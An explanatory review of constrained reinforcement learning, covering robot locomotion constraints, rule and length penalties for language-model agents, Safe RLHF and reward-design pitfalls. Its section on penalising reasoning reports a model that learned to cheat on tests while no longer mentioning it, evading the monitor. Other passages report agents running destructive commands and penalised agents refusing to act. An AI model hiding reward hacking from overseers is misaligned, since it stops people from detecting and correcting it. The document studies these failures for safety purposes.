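A reward with ten or more terms takes a long time to tune. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) says this often takes months for walking robots, and it replaces most of the terms with eleven constraints. The reward keeps three parts: a term for following the commanded speed, a torque penalty and a penalty on both kinds of change in action. Six of the constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. The other five limit an average, such as the speed at which feet slide. Keeping torque and jitter as penalties makes sense because less of either is always better, whereas lifting a foot higher than it needs to clear the ground has no benefit.

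To enforce the limits, they add a logarithm of the remaining margin to the objective:

$$J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k}\log\big(d_k - J_k(\pi)\big).$$

As the side cost $J_k$ approaches its limit $d_k$, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. This acts as a penalty with weight $1/\big(t(d_k - J_k)\big)$. At the paper's setting of $t = 100$, the weight is 0.02 when the margin $d_k - J_k$ is 0.5 and 1 when the margin is 0.01. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the weight depends on the current margin and not on past violations.

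The formula doesn't work for a policy that breaks a limit, and an untrained policy breaks several. Kim and colleagues therefore set a temporary limit just above the current cost. As the steep penalty near this limit pushes the cost down, they lower the temporary limit until the real one can replace it.

They trained seven simulated robots this way, from an 11-kilogram quadruped to the 1.9-metre biped Atlas. They had to retune only one of the three reward weights, the one on torque. They also adjusted some limits to suit the size of the robot, but a limit such as "lift each foot at least 7 centimetres" is easier to adjust than a weight. Two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked in the real world over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, joint angles were outside their range 0.7% of the time, joint speeds 0.1% and torques 0.2%,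 against a limit of 2.5%.

For comparison, they tuned a conventional reward with twelve terms for Raibo and used it unchanged on a robot twice as heavy. The second robot followed commands poorly and moved its hips oddly, while the version with constraints transferred well. Raibo itself at first followed commands better with the conventional reward, but the gap almost disappeared when both versions used the same formula for rewarding speed.

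Kim and colleagues also recorded how many rounds of tuning it took to stop a simple simulated robot from touching the ground with its body, sliding its feet and ignoring the desired gait. It took nine rounds with penalties and three with constraints. The comparison somewhat favoured constraints, because the first two penalty weights started at 1 and ended at 10,000 and 1,000, so several rounds went into finding the right order of magnitude. An experienced designer might have started closer. Still, the constraints worked at the first value tried, because a limit such as "at most 0.1 metres per second of sliding" has a meaning before any training.

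### Violations that put future reward at risk

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, enforce limits without a barrier, a multiplier or extra critics. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, it loses a share of its present and future reward, as if the episode had ended with some probability. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\prod_{t'\le t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\Big) r_t\Big], \qquad \delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Big).$$

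Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violation, and $p_i$ is the highest permitted chance of termination. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton-metre, the largest recent excess is 2, and $p_i$ is 0.25. Then $\delta$ is 0.125, and a robot expected to earn 80 more points is now expected to earn 70. A robot early in training that was expected to earn 8 loses only 1, so the penalty grows automatically as the robot improves.

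The simulated episode continues after a violation, so the robot can learn to recover. For most limits, Chane-Sane and colleagues raised $p_i$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They set it to 1 only for hard foot impacts and knee or body collisions. When they set it to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so receives no reward.

The robot was the Solo-12, the small quadruped that Aractingi and colleagues had trained with a long list of weighted penalties. The new reward had a single term, for following speed commands. Counting each joint and foot separately, there were more than 60 constraints, including limits on torque and on how fast the action could change. In simulation on flat ground, the method earned about 15% more reward than a competing constraint method and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with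 8% for the other method.

They then sent the real robot over an obstacle course. Each success rate for a single obstacle comes from 40 attempts.

| Version | Stairs, frontal | Stairs, sideways | Slope | High platform | Average success | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a limit | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
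| Style limits always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

In the first two versions, limits on style, such as keeping the body level, applied only on flat ground. A robot can't climb a platform with a level body, and most attempts failed when these limits applied everywhere. When speed was a reward, the robot often avoided taking the stairs sideways. When speed was a limit, avoiding them violated the limit, so the robot climbed more often but exceeded the torque limit more. These tests compared only versions of the same method, and a motion-capture system supplied the map of the obstacles.

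The formula for $\delta$ uses only the largest violation. As Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, breaking several limits at once is therefore penalised no more than breaking the worst of them. A robot that is already over its torque limit can shake without increasing $\delta$ until the shaking becomes the largest violation.

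Dividing by the largest recent violation causes another problem when a task has rough and delicate phases. If the rough phase produces violations of 100 newtons, a violation of 1 newton in the delicate phase gives a $\delta$ of at most 0.0025, which is too small to deter the robot. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a simulated spacecraft that catches tumbling debris. They split each affected limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials, while a version with a single limit failed as they had predicted.

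### When a violation makes penalties cheaper

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. The lunar study examines what happens when a designer forgets this and combines the method with ordinary penalties. A violation multiplies the whole reward by $1-\delta$, including the penalties:

$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - \lambda\psi) = (1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi ,$$

where $r^+$ is the task reward and $\psi$ is a side cost such as power. The discount arrives at the worst moment, because the violent movements that break a torque limit also use the most power.

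A robot might receive a power penalty of 0.4 per step when it moves calmly and 0.6 when it lunges. If one lunge breaks a torque limit and sets $\delta$ to 0.25, the power penalty for that lunge falls from 0.6 to 0.45. This is only 0.05 more than the penalty for moving calmly, instead of 0.2 more. Whether the lunge increases the robot's total reward depends on its future rewards. A beginner that receives a task reward of 0.2 per step has a net reward of −0.2 per step when it moves calmly, or −20 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. A single lunge multiplies everything from that step onwards by 0.75 and raises the total to about −15. For a trained robot that receives a task reward of 1 per step, a lunge would reduce the expected total from 60 to 45.

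The perverse incentive is thus strongest for beginners and heavily penalised robots, whose future rewards add up to less than zero. The same incentive drives a penalised agent to crash and end its episode. If the lunge broke a hard constraint, $\delta$ would be 1 and the beginner's total would rise to zero.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues propose to make every term a bounded positive reward. Instead of subtracting $\lambda\psi$, the designer adds $\omega e^{-\psi/\mu}$, which is largest when the side cost is zero and never becomes negative. For power and for changes of action, their terms are

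$$\omega\, e^{-P/\mu} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\omega}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\lvert a_{t,j}-a_{t-1,j}\rvert/\sigma},$$

where $P$ is the total power of a group of joints and $\mu$ is half its nominal peak. The legs and the arm have separate terms. With $\omega$ and $\mu$ set to 1 in the example, calm movement earns a bonus of 0.67 per step and a lunge earns 0.55.

| Robot | Form of the power term | Always calm | One lunge, then calm |
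|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Penalty | −20 | −15 |
| Trained | Penalty | 60 | 45 |
| Beginner | Bounded bonus | 87 | 65 |
| Trained | Bounded bonus | 167 | 125 |

With the bonus, violating a constraint can only lose the robot reward. A designer could also add a constant to the reward at every step. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applied the same constraint method to a robot with a camera, adds 0.5 per step and then raises any negative total to zero. But this clipping can make penalties ineffective, as described earlier, and no constant can always prevent negative totals if a penalty has no maximum.

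The bounded bonus also has drawbacks. It is almost flat at high power use, so a robot that uses far too much power gains little by using slightly less. It doesn't remove the inaction trap either. A robot that stands still and uses no power earns the full bonus of 1 per step, or 100 in total, which is more than the beginner's 87.

### What each limit contributed

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested their reward on a simulated quadruped with an arm, which had to move its gripper to a given position under lunar gravity. They trained one policy with all the reward's limits and three with some removed. The table gives the share of time each policy spent over a limit, averaged over 5,000 10-second episodes. They measured every limit for every policy, including those removed in training.

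| Limit | All limits | No soft limits | No speed limit | No limit on joint deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Body speed | 11.6% | 22.7% | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| Joint deviation from normal pose | 6.5% | 38.6% | 7.9% | 52.9% |
| Foot slippage | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

All four policies earned the bonuses for low power and smooth action, but the bonuses alone did not keep the robot within its operating range. Without soft limits, the knees exceeded their torque limit 14% of the time. Removing one limit mostly affected the behaviour it governed, so a designer could change one without retuning the rest. The policy with all limits never broke a hard constraint, such as the ban on falling. The experiment removed limits but kept the form of the reward, so it does not measure how much the bounded bonuses helped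 compared with penalties.

The policy with all limits still exceeded the body speed limit 11.6% of the time because of how the task was designed. Episodes lasted 10 seconds and the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so a robot that obeyed the limit of 0.25 metres per second had to move at exactly that speed for the whole episode to reach them. Exceeding the limit removed at most a quarter of the remaining reward, so the robot could do so briefly and still benefit from reaching the target.

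## Language-model agents: experiments and reports from training

Language models also develop unwanted habits. An assistant may phone a customer who asked not to be contacted, overwrite a file without reading it, or write pages of reasoning about a simple sum. Some of these habits help the model complete its task. Engineers discourage them with penalties and limits, as they do with robots, but penalties work differently under the usual way of training language models.

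### Comparing several attempts at one task

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. When the model works as an agent, some of the tokens form commands that another program carries out, such as placing a call or running a test.

Many training systems now do without a critic. As described earlier, they compare a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above average. The score usually depends only on the outcome, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The learning signal for attempt $i$ is its *advantage*,

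$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

This signal does not reflect conduct that leaves the outcome unchanged. Suppose two attempts settle a billing dispute, but in one the agent calls the customer at midnight. Both attempts have the same advantage, so training reinforces the midnight call as much as the rest of that attempt. Li and Shi add that breaking a rule often raises the success rate, because shortcuts save time.

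### A separate penalty for breaking rules

Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls and handle customer service for their users. He and Shi propose keeping the outcome reward and adding a second score for individual actions. A simple program checks each action against a list of rules, using only the action and the state before it. If the action breaks a rule, the program applies a penalty to that action's tokens only. If the action fulfils a duty, such as checking the caller's identity before changing an account, the program adds a credit.

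Li and Shi normalise the outcome score and the rule score separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward does not mask rare penalties. In one set of file-handling tasks, merging the rule score into a single total for each attempt doubled the number of training episodes needed.

The first experiments tested the method on simulated system administration and customer service. The rules required agents to check a precondition before acting, not to repeat a request that had just been refused, and to read something before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they did not avoid violations by doing less.

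Li and Shi ran a more realistic test on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real commands into a computer. They penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete a database, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method.

| Average per episode | Outcome reward only | With penalty for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
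| Productive actions | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. Violations fell by a factor of almost six, and every run with the penalty had fewer than any run without it. The agent trained only on outcomes committed nearly one violation per productive action, while the penalised agent committed about one per 20 productive actions.

However, both agents failed about nine in ten tasks. The experiment shows that a penalty can make an unsuccessful agent much less destructive, but a more capable agent might find destructive shortcuts that do raise its success rate, and the penalty would then have to outweigh that advantage. Li and Shi expect the penalty's benefit to persist at higher success rates but say this still needs testing.

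### Learning when every attempt fails

If all eight attempts at a task fail, they all have the same outcome reward. Every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens when all eight succeed. Li and Shi describe both cases with a formula for the variance within a group. If the total reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome and $\Phi$ the score for conduct, then

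$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When every attempt has the same outcome, the first and third terms are zero, so the model can learn only from differences in conduct. Suppose four attempts all fail to fix a bug, and two of them delete a folder along the way. The outcome reward is the same for all four, but a penalty for the deletion gives those two attempts negative advantages and the other two positive ones.

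A reward for partial progress could help in the same way, but only if some attempts make progress. On a benchmark of software repairs, Li and Shi considered rewarding the share of hidden tests that the agent's repair passed. A model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts at the problems where partial progress was possible, and none passed any test, so this reward would have taught it nothing. Bad actions are much easier to find in an unskilled model's attempts, so Li and Shi consider penalties the more dependable signal.

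Another test used a different set of software repairs, which a model with 8 billion parameters almost never solved. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With credits for testing and editing, and penalties for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested, productive actions rose to 6.5 per episode in one run and 11.4 in the other, but the agent still fixed no bugs. Part of the increase is expected because the credits reward these actions. The penalised behaviours also became less frequent, which the credits do not directly explain.

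### The inaction trap in practice

When every attempt fails, penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. Li and Shi tested this with a 30-billion-parameter model that proves theorems by submitting steps to a proof-checking program. They compared five training signals, with three runs each.

A penalty for invalid steps, with no reward for finishing the proof, reduced success to almost zero in every run. The agent could avoid invalid steps by attempting no steps at all. The agent kept working under all three signals without a penalty, even one that gave credit for any valid step, useful or not. Combining a penalty with credit for progress gave the least predictable results. Two runs collapsed, and one reached perfect success.

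The same problem appeared in simulated airline customer service, where the agent had to decide what a customer was entitled to. Li and Shi added general rules, such as confirming before a risky action. The agent could most easily follow that rule by avoiding risky actions altogether, even those customers needed, and it stopped acting within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this but on average did no better than the outcome reward alone.

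This result qualifies the paper's main claim, that penalties reliably teach agents rules that don't affect task success. Penalties did so in the system-administration tasks, where an agent could easily follow the rules and still finish. But even a sensible rule can stop an agent from learning its task when refusing to act is much easier than acting correctly.

### Four design rules

Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments. The first is to penalise specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. The second is to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, since a penalty alone leads to inaction.

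The third rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action. A penalty for changing an account without checking the caller's identity discourages the change but does not teach the agent to check. Removing the credits made learning slower and less stable. However, when Li and Shi kept the credits after the agent had learned the rules, the agent padded its episodes with unnecessary compliance steps. They therefore phase out both credits and penalties once violations are rare.

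Part of the fourth rule is that the agent must sometimes perform the correct action early in training, because a credit cannot reinforce an action the agent never takes. In one test, the agent could change a protected file only after reading an access list and requesting permission. Otherwise the change appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the list, even when instructed to, and every method that used rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. Adding a single demonstration to the training data raised the success rate on new examples to 100%.

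The rule also requires a measure that the agent cannot game. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a critic, a copy of the model that classified each action as a violation or not. The critic caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Agents penalised by the critic committed 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. With the fixed rule, violations fell to 0.38 per episode and average success was 33%.

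Li and Shi say that the agent games a learned critic, but this comparison suggests that the problem is false alarms. A critic that stayed unchanged during training did just as badly, and they attribute its failure to the innocent actions it penalised. The advantage of the fixed rule is also less certain than they suggest. They call it decisive in every run, but one complete success and two failures would produce a success rate of 33% with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points over three runs, as reported.

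Li and Shi ran these experiments on cheaper tasks than real phone calls, which are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. They expect the mechanism to carry over to real calls, but not the numbers. A person also had to write each penalty, which assumes that someone knows the rules before the agent breaks them.

### Length as a side cost

Excessive length is probably the most common unwanted side effect in language-model training. Models trained to solve hard problems write out long chains of reasoning, and each token takes time and electricity. Rewarding correct answers does not discourage this, and the extra reasoning sometimes helps. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties as a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient.

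With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per token, training maximises $\text{Acc}(L) - \lambda L$, where $\text{Acc}(L)$ is accuracy at a length of $L$ tokens. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with 1,000 tokens, 70% with 2,000 and 72% with 4,000. At a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, these lengths score 0.58, 0.66 and 0.64, so training should favour 2,000 tokens. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) calls this premature compression, because accuracy could still rise with more tokens.

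This objection to the final result is weak, because a designer who chose this weight has decided that two more points of accuracy are not worth 2,000 tokens. It is stronger early in training, when the model has not yet learned to use longer reasoning well. The paper's method therefore rewards length until accuracy stops improving, and then penalises it.

*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the length penalty while the model answers as accurately as it did before shortening began, and lowers it when accuracy drops. Ho and colleagues used the same idea for game characters.

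### Fixed and adjusted length penalties compared

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, compared a fixed penalty with a Lagrange multiplier and kept the rest of the training the same. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If the answer's length $L$ exceeds the target $L_t$, training reduces the reward $r$ to

$$\max\Big(-1,\; r - \lambda\Big(\frac{L}{L_t} - 1\Big)\Big).$$

The fixed version keeps $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 0.2, and the adjusted version starts from the same value. The table gives average results on four sets of competition mathematics problems, for models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters.

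| Model and target | Original: accuracy | Tokens | Fixed: accuracy | Tokens | Adjusted: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 4,000 | 33.1% | 15,727 | 31.5% | 6,635 | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion, 12,000 | 75.5% | 19,553 | 73.5% | 15,953 | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| 4 billion, 8,000 | 75.5% | 19,553 | 69.9% | 12,072 | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The adjusted penalty was clearly better than the fixed penalty for the smaller model, whose answers were 11% shorter and more often correct. For the larger model, the advantage was smaller at a target of 12,000 and almost disappeared at 8,000. On two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the larger model was slightly more accurate with the fixed penalty at 12,000 and with the adjusted penalty at 8,000.

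The comparison included only one fixed weight per setting. The smaller model's answers began at about four times the target length on these tests, so its multiplier probably rose well above 0.1. A higher fixed weight might have closed some of the gap.

With the adjusted penalty, the average length over the four sets was still above the target in all three cases, although the larger model met its target on the easiest set. The multiplier responds only to the length of answers during training, where Li and colleagues report that the model soon met the target. Harder problems can still lead to longer answers. The reward formula may also contribute, because only correct answers incur a length penalty. A wrong answer earns −1, the lowest possible reward, however long it is.

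### Limits on the average length

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets an average budget of $B$ tokens per answer. An average suits the task because hard problems need more reasoning than easy ones. The usual Lagrangian method subtracts $\lambda(L-B)/B$ from the reward for an answer of $L$ tokens. In practice this drove the model towards extremely short answers, because shortening an answer raised the reward even when it was already far below the budget.

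Liu and colleagues therefore penalise only the tokens above the budget, as LEASH does. This makes training more stable, but penalising the excess in each answer is not the same as limiting the average, as explained earlier. They prove that this change lowers the reward by at most $B/L_{\max}$, a bound they call conservative, where $B$ is the budget and $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer allowed. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, the bound allows a loss of 50 percentage points of accuracy, so it has little practical value here.

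They also cap the multiplier. A correct answer earns 1 before the penalty and a wrong one earns 0, so a large enough penalty would give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long correct one. The model could then learn to guess quickly instead of working out the answer, which is a version of the inaction trap. With these settings the cap is about 1, so any correct answer below the maximum length still earns a positive reward.

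The experiments compared this method with several others on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Efficient-Reasoning uses a fixed penalty weight. ThinkPrune cuts off every answer at a hard length limit, which it lowers in stages. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens | DeepSeek: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
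| Reward for correct answers only | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Efficient-Reasoning (fixed penalty) | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| ThinkPrune (cut-off) | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| LACONIC (adjusted multiplier) | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

The model trained with the adjusted multiplier had the highest accuracy of the trained models and the shortest answers of those in the table. Another method produced even shorter answers from DeepScaleR, at 2,231 tokens, but reduced accuracy to 45.4%.

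Much of the shortening occurred even without the length penalty. Training on correct answers alone reduced length by 33% and 51% in the two models, and also reduced accuracy. The likely reason is that training cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, before longer attempts could reach a conclusion. Compared with this version, adding the penalty reduced length by a further 29% for DeepScaleR and 40% for DeepSeek. It raised accuracy by 1.9 points for DeepScaleR and hardly changed it for DeepSeek.

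*DLER* (2025) casts doubt on how much the form of the penalty matters. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter model with an improved recipe and several kinds of length penalty. Cutting answers off at a limit worked as well as more complicated penalties, or better. Changing the penalty made answers either shorter and less accurate or longer and more accurate. A hard limit that looks inferior under one training recipe may therefore do as well as other penalties under another. All these comparisons used fairly small models, trained or tested mainly on mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

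### Limits on harmful answers

Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to measure than length, so developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. With a single score, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in every comparison, and the developer can't easily change that balance later.

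In 2023, Dai and colleagues separated the two in a method called Safe RLHF. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One set of judgements trained a reward model $r$ and the other a cost model $c$. The language model $\pi$ then solves the constrained problem

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d,$$

where $x$ is the user's request and $y$ the answer. A Lagrange multiplier supplies the penalty weight during training, and another term keeps the model close to its original version. A model that refuses every request could meet the limit, but it would earn little for helpfulness.

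As with any average constraint, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Enforcing the limit also depends on a finite sample. If 4 of 100 test answers are harmful and the limit is 5%, the model appears to comply, but the true rate could easily be 8%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies its limit. The paper's method instead requires high confidence that the model meets the limit. This accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the cost model, which may give a harmful answer a low score.

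*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. The same paper describes another 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average, to address rare but very harmful answers.

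### Penalising what a model writes about its behaviour

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers can read to see how the model reached its result. If a model cheats on a programming task, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases, its reasoning may mention this. A developer might be tempted to penalise any reasoning that mentions cheating.

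The reasoning is only a sign of the behaviour. Suppose cheating earns 0.3 more reward than honest work, and a program subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly now earns 0.2 less than honest work, but cheating silently still earns 0.3 more, however large the penalty. The best policy is therefore to cheat without mentioning it, and the developer loses a useful warning. The penalty on steering reversals had the same flaw, since the robot could replace them with surges that the counter missed.

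Google reported a case of this in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. They use it to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

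Open cheating fell by less than the 61% figure suggests. If 100 solutions involved cheating at the start and 126 at the end, the model would have mentioned it in about 89 cases at first and 80 later, a 10% fall. Silent cheating would have risen from about 11 cases to 46. This assumes that the 26% increase applies to the number of cheating solutions, which the report measures only indirectly. A developer who watched only the wording of the reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

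Google also examined a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the grader. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased cheating itself, because models often learn more shortcuts as training continues and the quoted passage does not include how much cheating rose in the comparison run.

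The affected run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model, shows that a model can learn to stop mentioning a behaviour while still doing it. Google analysed the run afterwards and had not designed it as an experiment, so it can't show how often the same thing would happen with other models, tasks or penalty weights.

Penalising the behaviour itself avoids this problem, but only where the developer can detect the behaviour. Li and Shi's program detects destructive commands whatever the agent writes about them, though an agent might still find a harmful command that is not on the list. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

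Hu and colleagues instead let the model learn from the cheating that the monitor detects, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The model gains nothing by hiding its cheating, because detection does not reduce its reward. In their experiments, deleting these parameters also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

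## How designers choose penalties in practice

Most designers choose penalty weights and limits by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until they are satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers how they had written the rewards in their published papers, and all eight teams that answered had used trial and error.

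Knox and colleagues consider it appropriate to change a reward when designers learn something about what they want by watching the agent. A designer who sees a trained robot twitch and realises that the twitching matters has good reason to penalise it. It is riskier to change a reward only because one algorithm learns better with the new version.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues measured this risk on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

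Researchers trained ten Q-learning agents with each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was only 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for two learning rates. With one of the rewards, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

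Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards written by people, the agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, the same reward led to an average of 232,055 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 new runs, and the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. They had picked this case for its large gap, so some shrinkage was likely, but the difference was still ninefold.

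Some of the disagreement between rankings of rewards has other causes. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so rankings made with different discount factors partly compare different problems. Chance also reorders rewards that are about equally good. But changing the learning rate also produced very different rankings, even though it doesn't affect which policy is best. A designer who copies a penalty weight from a published paper but uses another algorithm therefore can't expect the same result. Comparisons between algorithms are also unfair if researchers tuned the reward with only one of them.

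### What experts write in an hour

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could for the same task. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried an average of 4.1 rewards each. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of participants added shaping rewards.

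Of the final rewards, 53% were invalid, meaning that the best policy under them failed at the task in some layouts. The share of valid rewards was 83% when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The most common mistake was to rate how good each state is without considering how the ratings add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This ranking looks sensible, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever, much as the bicycle agent did well by riding in circles. An agent that does this earns 0.3 per step. One that goes to eat earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 while eating and −9 on the thirsty walk back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never becomes thirsty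 on the way to the food. While designing their rewards, 83% of participants rated states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Twenty-two participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. However, participants knew that the researchers would judge them on an agent trained with the algorithm they chose, so they had no reason to care how their reward did with the others. The result shows that hand-tuned rewards often don't transfer between algorithms, but it doesn't show that these participants chose badly for their own agents.

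### Eight checks and the crash rate a reward tolerates

Knox and colleagues audited the rewards in 19 papers on autonomous driving, ten of them in detail, and developed eight checks that a designer can make without retraining an agent.

| Check | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward favour a way of driving instead of a result? | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
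| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | Crashing halfway has a higher return than staying parked |
| Does it tolerate a sensible amount of risk? | Driving has a higher return than parking even with frequent crashes |
| Does it have a loophole? | A racing car keeps to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Does it leave out an outcome? | Without a term for passenger comfort, harsh acceleration loses no reward |
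| Does it count an outcome twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | All eight teams that described their process did |
| Did the designer describe the whole task? | Only one of the ten papers examined in detail did so thoroughly |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while a failure on the others is a warning. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping rewards. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those papers closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping might change the best policy.

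A designer can look for a loophole by taking an episode that contains the unwanted behaviour, imagining the same episode without it and comparing the returns. For example, the twitching robot's return is 0.86 and the calm robot's is 0.84.

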